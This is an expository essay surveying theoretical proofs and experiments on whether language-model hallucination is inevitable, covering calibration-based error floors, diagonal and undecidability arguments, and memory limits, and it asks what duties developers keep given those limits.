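# Theoretical results that language model hallucination is inevitable, and the duties that survive them

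## What is claimed, and the concepts the argument needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Some of their output is plausible, confident and false, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. One real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and a reliable human assistant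 who had never heard of it would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context.

A mistake about an acronym does little harm. A made-up capacity limit for a lift would be more serious, as the same paper points out, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting invented cases they believed were real. Since 2024, several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists have published proofs that errors of this kind are unavoidable under various assumptions, while others have published results that point the opposite way. If error-free output is impossible, what the companies that build these systems still owe their users depends a good deal on exactly what is impossible.

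### How developers build a language model

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model on an enormous collection of text until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The result is a base model, which is formally a probability distribution over strings of text. One can use it to score an existing passage or to generate a new one word by word. OpenAI notes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the training text has no labels marking each statement as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

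Pretraining optimizes a language model to predict text well, which is a different goal from stating only truths. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting text well. But a program that makes up whole sentences of that form will nearly always make up false ones, because very few of the possible combinations of person, lunch, place and day ever happened.

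Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. This stage removes some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories absorbed from the training text, and can make the model more ready to admit ignorance. Success so far is partial, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame on the tests the field uses to rank models, most of which give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward a guess. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, whose products are among those at issue. In a talk on the same work, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) argued that post-training under such scoring makes hallucination worse.

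### Hallucination, calibration, abstention and coverage

In the strict sense, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. A spelling mistake is an error but not a hallucination, and a false sentence in a story the user requested is neither. The theoretical papers do not all use this definition, which causes some of their disagreements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assume that every input has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination. By that standard, an honest "I don't know" is usually a hallucination. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to this but agrees that hallucination is inevitable. By contrast, Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, counts only a wrong yes or a wrong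 no as a hallucination.

A predictor is calibrated if the events to which it assigns a given probability happen about that often. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. A forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. A language model's probabilities are for the text it might produce. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and post-training tends to make them less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse calibration after it. This matters because some of the impossibility results apply only to models that are calibrated or close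 to it.

Abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report results that show how the two interact with error. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models the scoring rule.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
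|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer, share of all questions | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Wrong, share of answered questions | about 57% | about 79% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Ranking the models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. But counting only answered questions makes GPT-5-mini's advantage look smaller, and it still got more of those wrong than right. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all questions or only of answered ones. Imamura observes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, though nobody would want to use it.

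### Three claims that "inevitable" runs together

When people say that hallucination is inevitable, they may have any of the following in mind:

1. Some error will occur on some input.
2. Errors will occur at a rate above a stated floor.
3. No design could avoid errors.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli defend the claim that every language model makes some error on some input. They argue that for any language model a computer can run, there is a possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match on infinitely many inputs. Imamura gives a simpler version and treats it as an immediate consequence of results from the 1930s. No computable procedure can correctly answer every question in certain families of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A system that must always answer yes or no will therefore get some of them wrong.

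Neither argument establishes how often a model will hallucinate. A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely, because an infinite set of inputs can have a probability as small as one likes, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than twenty words, but a model that failed on every one of them would still fail less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues accept the impossibility theorem and prove a version of it themselves, but they argue that it cannot explain the errors users actually meet, which they attribute to the training data and the algorithms.

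A floor on the rate of error tells a developer far more than a proof that some error exists. Kalai and Vempala derive one for calibrated models. On facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of hallucination must be close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, or higher. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of them. *Innovation* (2026) ties the floor to how far a model's output goes beyond the facts in its training data, with hallucination rising in proportion. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the rate itself and sorts idealised families of languages by how much persistent error a generator needs in order to produce them. Each floor applies only to models that meet certain conditions. Kalai and Vempala explicitly caution readers against taking their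 bound to mean that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can lower the rate by making the model less calibrated.

The strongest claim is that no design could avoid errors, and this is probably the one that most readers take away from a headline. If it is taken literally, a single counterexample refutes it, and Kalai and colleagues supplied one in 2025. Their imaginary system consists of a calculator and a database of questions with answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it responds "I don't know" to everything else. Bowen Xu in effect replies that people do not want a machine that repeats only what it has stored. If someone tells a system that 1+1=2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, the system ought to be able to work out twice one, but once it draws conclusions beyond its data, it can draw wrong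 ones.

Both points seem right, and together they narrow the claim. The remaining dispute is whether any design could avoid errors while doing what people want from a general-purpose assistant. How much they want from it and how often they would accept "I don't know" are not mathematical questions.

The three claims are often confused. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025), a paper on the ethics of chatbots in mental health care, cites Kalai and Vempala as having proved that all language models inevitably hallucinate, which omits their condition about calibration and ignores their disclaimer. The Decoder titled its news report on OpenAI's explanation of hallucination *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, but OpenAI's own post lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because models can abstain. The same post also says that some errors are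 inevitable when a model tries to learn facts that follow no pattern, and its main example is pretraining. The two statements are compatible if the reader distinguishes the base model from the finished assistant, but a hurried reader may miss that distinction.

### Why the difference matters for what developers owe

"Ought implies can" is the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. Philosophers dispute how widely it applies. Even if one grants it, the theorems alone do not settle any question of duty, because they concern models, while obligations fall on the people and companies that build them. A proof that a given kind of model must err does not show that its developer had no alternative, such as building a different kind, adding a check, or keeping the model out of some kinds of work.

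Suppose a developer's assistant tells building staff how many people a lift can carry. If we know for certain only that the assistant will make some error on some input, the developer cannot owe a guarantee that covers every conceivable question. Very little else follows, because the unavoidable errors might all be on questions that nobody will ever type. In that case, the principle would not excuse a wrong answer about the lift.

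A floor on the error rate would excuse more, but only up to the floor. If the best achievable rate for some type of fact were 20%, a developer at 20% might plead inability, but a developer at 30% could not, at least for the extra 10 percentage points. The excuse also depends on the conditions under which the floor holds. Suppose the floor applies only to calibrated models, and the developer could have accepted worse calibration to get fewer falsehoods. The inability then seems to result from the developer's own choice, and it is far from obvious that such an inability excuses anything.

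If no design could avoid errors, then under the principle nobody could owe error-free answers about lifts or anything else. A developer could still warn users, arrange for someone to verify the figure, or decline to offer the assistant for this purpose. Any complaint after an accident would have to be that the developer failed to do one of these things, rather than simply that the answer was false.

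### The views to be weighed

Theorists take two broad positions on whether error is inevitable. The first is that a system that answers general questions in an open-ended world will sometimes state falsehoods, whatever its builders do. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue this from computability, and Bowen Xu argues it on the grounds that no finite experience guarantees that the future will resemble the past. The second is that error is avoidable under certain conditions, though its proponents differ over what these are. For Kalai and colleagues they include leaving some questions unanswered. Imamura, who takes the forced-answer result as settled, shows that in some formal domains a system that never errs must abstain even on questions that have a provable answer. Suzuki and colleagues claim only that the probability of error can be made close to zero, given training data of sufficient quality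 and quantity.

There are three competing views about which duties survive these results. The simplest applies "ought implies can" directly and holds that a developer does no wrong when its model produces a falsehood the developer could not have prevented.

Another view is that people must accept some error from models, much as they accept it from one another. Bowen Xu recommends tolerating hallucination as a structural feature of systems that generalise, and Suzuki and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues that advises people to "live with" hallucinations. Acceptance differs from excuse because someone has to decide how much error is acceptable and on whose behalf, and a developer can then fall short of that standard. A person can also hold this view while thinking that a model could avoid every falsehood by answering less often, if they prefer a few falsehoods to many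 questions left unanswered.

The remaining view is that fallibility limits where people may use a model. Its supporters can concede that no one will ever build an error-free assistant and still object to putting a fallible one in charge of drug doses or load limits. They judge a use by whether someone can catch a false output before it does harm, without too much effort or expense. They could accept an invented meaning for "PGGB" in a casual chat, but they would want a person to check the assistant's figure for the lift against the manufacturer's plate.

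## The statistical case that calibrated models must sometimes state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala derived their 2024 floor from a theorem that applies only to what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary in this sense, but anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared.

### Facts that appear only once

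The theorem's assumptions favor the model. Each training document contains at most one arbitrary statement, every such statement is true, and the world never changes. False statements far outnumber true ones. Given the training data, every statement outside it is equally likely to be true, which formalizes the idea that the facts have no pattern. This last assumption fails when people have regular habits. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn this and be right about lunches that no document had mentioned.

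Suppose a developer collects n documents at random from some source. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact that none of the n documents contains. No one can observe it directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a simple estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. This estimate, the singleton rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents.

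Suppose a sample has ten birthday notices, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two unknown people. The singleton rate is the share of notices whose person appears only once, which here is two in ten, or 20%. If one notice is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the other nine only if it was one of the two singletons, which happens two times in ten. This rate estimates the missing mass because the removed notice is like a new document being compared with a sample of nearly the original size. The estimate is very good for large samples, whatever the distribution of facts. A bound in the supplement to the Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues puts the estimate from 100 million examples within about 0.06 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability.

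Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's unprompted outputs that contain a false statement. Miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1. To compute it, one groups together the statements that the model produces about equally often, replaces each statement's true frequency with its group's average, and measures how far the model's probabilities are from these averages.

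The last term is tiny for the training sets that developers now use. The term before it depends on the type of fact. It is negligible for lunches, because the combinations of person, food, place and day that never happened far outnumber the real ones. But there are only 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, which makes the term about 0.82 and the 2024 lower bound too low to be useful. Birthdays are the standard illustration of this argument, but only the later theorem gave a useful bound for them.

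### Why new statements are mostly false

*Innovation* splits the reasoning behind the bound into two steps. The first concerns its central quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that is not in its training data. A calibrated model matches the frequencies of its source, at least on average over groups of statements, so if 20% of what the source would produce next is new, about 20% of what the model produces will be new as well. The second step is that nearly all of these new statements will be false. If one unseen statement in a million is true and the model cannot tell which, then on average only about one in a million of its new statements will be true.

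Conversely, the training data contains only truths, so any falsehood the model produces must be new, which is why the paper calls innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. A developer who gives up calibration therefore removes falsehoods of this kind only if doing so makes the model keep more closely to its training data.

Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination shrinks as the training set grows, and eventually disappears. *Innovation* also proves bounds that hold under those weaker assumptions but do not shrink in this way. More text can still help by reducing the missing mass, which lets a calibrated model produce fewer new statements, but it does not make those statements any more likely to be true.

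The near-equivalence depends entirely on the assumption that the model cannot distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A model that correctly multiplies two numbers it has never seen multiplied is also innovating by the definition, yet it states nothing false. The framework also has an odd notion of truth. It treats a fact as any statement that the source would sometimes produce, so a true statement that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

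### Turning a language model into a classifier

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave a more general argument for the same conclusion. It covers errors of any kind, including spelling mistakes and bad arithmetic. Its premise is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model rarely produced errors, one could use its probabilities to tell valid statements from errors. So where nobody can tell them apart, a calibrated model will produce errors.

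In the recognition task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier receives a statement and must decide whether it is valid or an error. The statement is chosen by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it is drawn from the source of the training text, whose statements are assumed to be valid. On tails, it is drawn from the possible errors, all with equal probability. A language model can serve as the classifier by answering "valid" if the probability it gives the statement is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. That threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often.

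| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The set of valid statements |
| E | The set of errors, meaning plausible statements that are not valid |
| p | The distribution of the training text, which gives all its probability to V |
| p̂ | The distribution of the base model's output |
| err | The probability that the model produces an error, or p̂(E) |
| err_iiv | The probability that the classifier is wrong in the coin-toss task |
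| A | The set of statements that the classifier accepts as valid |
| δ | The size of the gap between p̂(A) and p(A) |

With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

This is Theorem 1 in the version Nature published on 28 May 2026. The proof is short. Because the coin is fair, 2·err_iiv equals the share of all errors that the classifier accepts plus the probability under p of the valid statements that it rejects.

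The model gives each error that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts k errors, they make up a share k/|E| of all errors, and the model produces one of them with probability at least k/|E|. So the share of errors that the classifier accepts is no greater than the probability that the model produces an accepted error.

Everything in the training source is valid, so the rejected valid statements have probability 1 − p(A) under p. By the definition of δ, this is at most 1 − p̂(A) + δ. The term 1 − p̂(A) is the probability that the model produces something the classifier rejects, which may be an error or a valid statement. The model produces each rejected valid statement with probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|.

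Adding the two parts shows that 2·err_iiv is at most the probability of producing an accepted error, plus the probability of producing a rejected error, plus |V|/|E| + δ. The first two terms sum to err, so rearranging gives the theorem.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the model, having had no chance to learn it, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes err_iiv equal to one half. Since the classifier accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.73%.

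Suppose instead that the model puts all its probability on 1 January, which is the wrong date. Then δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero, but the model is wrong every time. Miscalibration removes the proof that errors must occur, but whether it prevents any errors depends on how the model is miscalibrated.

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. The only substantive change is that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

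### Why pretraining makes δ small

The theorem is of interest mainly if base models typically have a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that they should, because pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over passages x from the training source, so it is low when the model gives high probability to the text that occurs there.

Suppose that 60% of the model's own output lies above the threshold, but only 50% of the training text does. The model then gives too much probability to its high-probability statements. Multiplying every probability above the threshold by a number s slightly below 1, then rescaling so that the total is 1 again, would lower the loss. The rate at which the loss changes with s, at s = 1, is exactly p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, a small adjustment of s in one direction or the other would reduce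 the loss that the model is trained to minimise. If the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, training should already have made them.

The same reasoning explains why pretraining does not produce a model that merely recites. A program that repeats random passages from error-free training data never errs. But it gives zero probability to every passage outside that data, and −log 0 is infinite, so a single new passage from the source makes its loss infinite. Its δ would be roughly the missing mass, which is just large enough for the lower bound to allow an error rate of zero.

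A small δ is a modest requirement, because δ compares the model with the training text at a single threshold. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing the fractions of training passages and model outputs that lie above the threshold. The GPT-4 measurements are less direct because they cover calibration on multiple-choice questions, which, as Kalai and Vempala point out, differs from calibration over freely generated text. So the claim that δ is small in large base models rests mostly on the argument about the loss, which seems sound for a model that training has brought close to a minimum.

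### The birthday calculation

Theorem 3 applies all this to arbitrary facts. For each question there is one correct answer, which nature has chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes "I don't know", which counts as valid. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. If N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

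err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and err is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely, including in the total those it declines.

The proof in the Nature supplement by Kalai and colleagues starts from the fact that if the training data never gives a person's birthday, the finished model cannot depend on it. We can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training ended. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for this person. The chance that it rejects the true date is 265/365, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the wrong ones. These two error rates add up to 1, however many dates the classifier accepts, so on such people it does no better than random guessing. It follows that 2·err_iiv is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton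 rate estimates. Theorem 2 then completes the proof.

For birthdays written in a fixed format, |E| is 364. If 20 million of 100 million training examples each give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears in no other example, the singleton rate is 0.20. The term 2/|E| subtracts about 0.005 and the term in N about 0.015, which leaves a floor of about 0.18 − δ. A base model with a δ of 0.01 would therefore give a false date for at least about 17% of questions.

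The floor depends heavily on the size of the training set. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, it falls to about 0.08 − δ, and with ten thousand there is no floor. This is because the proof must allow for chance, which has a larger effect in small training sets, not because small training sets make models more truthful.

The second half of Theorem 3 shows that the floor could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every birthday in its training data. When asked about anyone else, it answers "I don't know" exactly as often as the source would, and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the example its error rate is at most about 0.20. The algorithm gives false dates only because its source usually gives a date for these people. Because it has a record of every birthday it has seen, it could avoid all of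 these errors by abstaining on the rest.

### Models that are too weak for the task

Not every floor in the paper depends on calibration. Theorem 4 concerns questions with exactly one valid response, where "I don't know" does not count. Suppose that each question offers at least C choices, and write opt for the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve as a classifier, with any threshold. Then

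err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt.

This formula has no δ. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the chance of accepting a response equals the probability the model gives it. On average, rejected correct answers contribute err/2 to the misclassification rate and accepted wrong answers contribute at most err/(2(C − 1)). Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, and the formula follows.

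Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so it must treat them alike. If the prompts come up equally often, it will be wrong at least half the time.

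A developer can eliminate errors like these by building a better model. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and reliably got 1. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, so they attribute the difference to the models themselves. Better reasoning does not lower the floor for arbitrary facts, because it cannot reveal a birthday that is not in the data.

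### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, investigated whether singletons and miscalibration have much effect in models that only roughly meet the proof's assumptions. They constructed the training data themselves, so they knew every true fact and could raise or lower the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated.

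Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then had it generate 10,000 new records. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A false share below the singleton rate is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality numerically, but treated it as a guide to which quantities should matter.

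They then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated some models by counting part of the training data twice. Repeating 312 records, about 6% of the training set in that experiment, halved hallucination in some cases. The model became overconfident about the repeated records and produced them more often, which left less probability for doubtful combinations. The effect vanished when they repeated every record, because the proportions did not change. Copying the whole training set would reduce the count of singletons to zero, but it would not help a developer, because the copies would contain no new facts and the theorem assumes that the examples are independent.

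The results for neural networks were more mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%. Today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what a developer could gain now. The researchers also acknowledge that a model trained in this way may bring up the repeated facts too often.

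These results are fair support for the theory in small models and artificial data. They are not a fully independent check, because the paper lists its two reviewers' initials and employers, which match those of Kalai and Vempala.

### Facts outside the bound, and the limits of memory

The statistical lower bound does not cover many of the errors people complain about. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. The same goes for errors in summarizing a user-supplied document, because each claim can be checked against the document. The bound also does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data.

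That last group includes most references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university's website and in several indexes, so only very recent publications are likely to be singletons. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Reported court cases presumably resemble articles in this respect, so the invented cases that the lawyers were fined for citing would also need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so much.

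Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, turn this suggestion into a theorem. They remove the problem of missing facts by assuming that the training data is perfect and that anything outside it counts as false. The model's only task is to take a claim and return a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is on the list of facts. This is hard because the model has a limited number of bits in which to store the list, and the facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims.

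Their theorem gives the minimum memory per fact that a model needs for a given level of error. This minimum equals the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the distributions of confidence scores for facts and for falsehoods. A model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

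A model needs about 10 bits per fact to accept only one falsehood in a thousand. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, it will still accept a thousand falsehoods for each fact. Reducing that to about one takes 20 bits per fact, and each further halving takes another bit. As long as the model accepts every fact, no finite number of bits per fact brings ε, the fraction of falsehoods it accepts, to zero in the limit that the theorem describes.

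Guo and Li show that when error is measured by logarithmic loss, the usual training objective, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and giving each falsehood either no confidence or the same confidence as a fact. Forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything is not optimal. Because some falsehoods receive the same confidence as facts, raising the confidence threshold for accepting a statement would not separate them. Guo and Li report the same tendency in small models that they trained on random strings, and in larger ones that they fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real book ISBNs.

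Whether this explains hallucination in the largest models depends on how much memory they have for such facts. With billions of parameters, they may have room for 20 bits per fact. Guo and Li reply that the usable amount is far smaller, because training discourages pure memorisation and because language and reasoning compete for the same space and do more to reduce the loss. This is plausible, but it is an argument about how training works, not a measurement of any commercial model. The theorem also limits only what the model itself stores, so a model that looks facts up in an external database does not have to fit them into its parameters. Kalai and Vempala also see a case for such a database, even if it contains nothing beyond the training data.

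## The case from computability and from the breadth of output

The statistical limits arise because some facts are missing from the training data or because the model has too little memory to store the facts it is given. Xu and colleagues claim a limit that would remain even with perfect data and unlimited training time. They use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. Other researchers treat a language as a set of valid strings and ask whether a program can learn to produce all of them without producing anything else.

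### A ground truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues define what they call a formal world, in which every possible input text has exactly one correct output. The ground truth is the rule that matches inputs to outputs, and it must be one that a computer program could follow. In training, the model is shown these input-output pairs one after another, as many as the developer likes. A model hallucinates with respect to a ground truth if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

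Xu and colleagues prove that no single training method can achieve this for every possible ground truth. They use a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the inputs and all the models under consideration, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. If the outputs were numbers, the corner of the resulting table might look like this:

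| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | **5** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The ground truth adds 1 to each number on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about input 1, model 2 about input 2, and so on. This proves Theorem 1: for any set of models that a program could list one by one, there is a computable ground truth with respect to which all of them hallucinate. Xu and colleagues point out that all existing language models belong to such a set, because their running times grow no faster than some fixed power of input length.

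Theorem 2 extends the result from one error per model to infinitely many. The correct output for input 3 has to differ from the outputs of models 1, 2 and 3, the correct output for input 4 has to differ from those of the first four models, and so on. Model 3 is therefore wrong about input 3 and every input after it. Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can still be negligibly rare.

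Theorem 3 covers every computable model, including those outside any such list. Xu and colleagues treat each model as a list with a single entry and construct a ground truth that the model's answers fail to match on infinitely many inputs. The ground truth now varies from model to model. They conclude that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers, because a model that checks its answers is still computable.

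### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The outputs in the bottom row are correct only because they differ from what particular models produce, and they have nothing to do with birthdays, lifts or anything else a user might ask about. Theorem 1 also allows for a model that never errs about that ground truth, as long as the model is not on the original list. Some program computes the bottom row, and a model could run that program. The theorems therefore rule out a universal learner, meaning one training method that succeeds whatever the ground truth is, but they do not show that any particular ground truth is impossible for a model to get right.

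*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the first two theorems and acknowledges that the proof needs a ground truth defined outside the set of models. But it also describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional", a claim that would require evidence about ordinary questions.

Bowen Xu objects that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model could in theory memorise the right answer to each input. This is mathematically sound but little help to a developer. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters that use only the 26 letters and a space, so nobody could collect the answers.

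In their discussion, Xu and colleagues relax the rule that makes "I don't know" a wrong output. A model may then decline any number of questions, but the diagonal argument still applies once it answers one that was not in its training data. They also accept that Theorem 3 does not cover a model that consults a database, search engine or calculator, because such a model learns about the ground truth from something other than example pairs. They consider it an open problem whether these aids can work at the scale of real tasks.

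Some of their other examples do not depend on a ground truth built from the models. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so any model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. At n = 40, the list has more than a trillion entries. No person could write it out either. Bowen Xu points out that a model can avoid answering such a request falsely by saying that it can't comply.

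### Undecidability

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, make the broader claim that hallucination has a non-zero probability at every stage, from compiling a model's training data to the final check of its answer. They call such errors structural and argue that no improvement in design, data or fact-checking can eliminate them.

Banerjee and colleagues' argument about training data follows the style of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof, which shows that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Suppose a model states that there are true facts beyond those in its training data. If the statement is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, they argue that nothing in the data can verify it, and they count unverifiable outputs as hallucinations too.

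But the sentence is true of any finite collection of data, so a model that produced it would not be hallucinating in the strict sense. Data can also sometimes verify a fact it does not contain. For example, records showing that Ana is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carl are enough to verify that Ana is older than Carl.

Banerjee and colleagues then turn to retrieval, the task of finding one fact in a large body of data. They use the acceptance problem, which asks whether a given program accepts a given string. Like the question of whether a program will ever stop, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gets every case right. They represent a request for a fact as a program that should accept the correct string and nothing else. They argue that a procedure that could always tell whether such a program does this would also solve the acceptance problem.

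The proof as written has a gap. If a program accepts the string and also accepts others, the procedure returns "no" when the correct answer to the acceptance problem is "yes". First altering the program so that it rejects every other string closes the gap.

The repaired result's bearing on hallucination is less clear. It would show that no general method can predict, for every possible program, whether the program will pick out the right string. A model could still pick the right string every time, even if no one could predict that it would. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues reason that models must hallucinate because they cannot detect and eliminate their own hallucinations. That does not follow, because a system that cannot certify its answers may still give correct ones.

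### Two later variants

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, arranges several such arguments in a hierarchy. The first level adapts the diagonal argument to models that give probabilities to many possible outputs. On a model's diagonal input, every output is correct except the model's most probable one, so the probability of an error is at least 1 divided by the number of possible outputs. If the outputs were the 100-character strings counted above, this minimum would be about 1 in 10¹⁴³.

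At the second level, the ground truth is whether a given program will ever stop running. This does not depend on the model being tested, so it avoids the main oddity of the diagonal construction. The third level concerns random text that contains more information than the model can store. Shi and colleagues give the practical example of reciting a paragraph from page 78 of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word.

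They treat a refusal as a failure. One of their examples is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A person could not meet the equivalent request either, and "I can't do that" seems the right answer.

In the same paper, Shi and colleagues describe what they call an absolute escape, in which the model consults an oracle, an imaginary device that always returns the correct answer. They present this as a theory of why retrieval from external documents works. But the proof succeeds because the oracle's answers define what is true, and no search engine's results do that.

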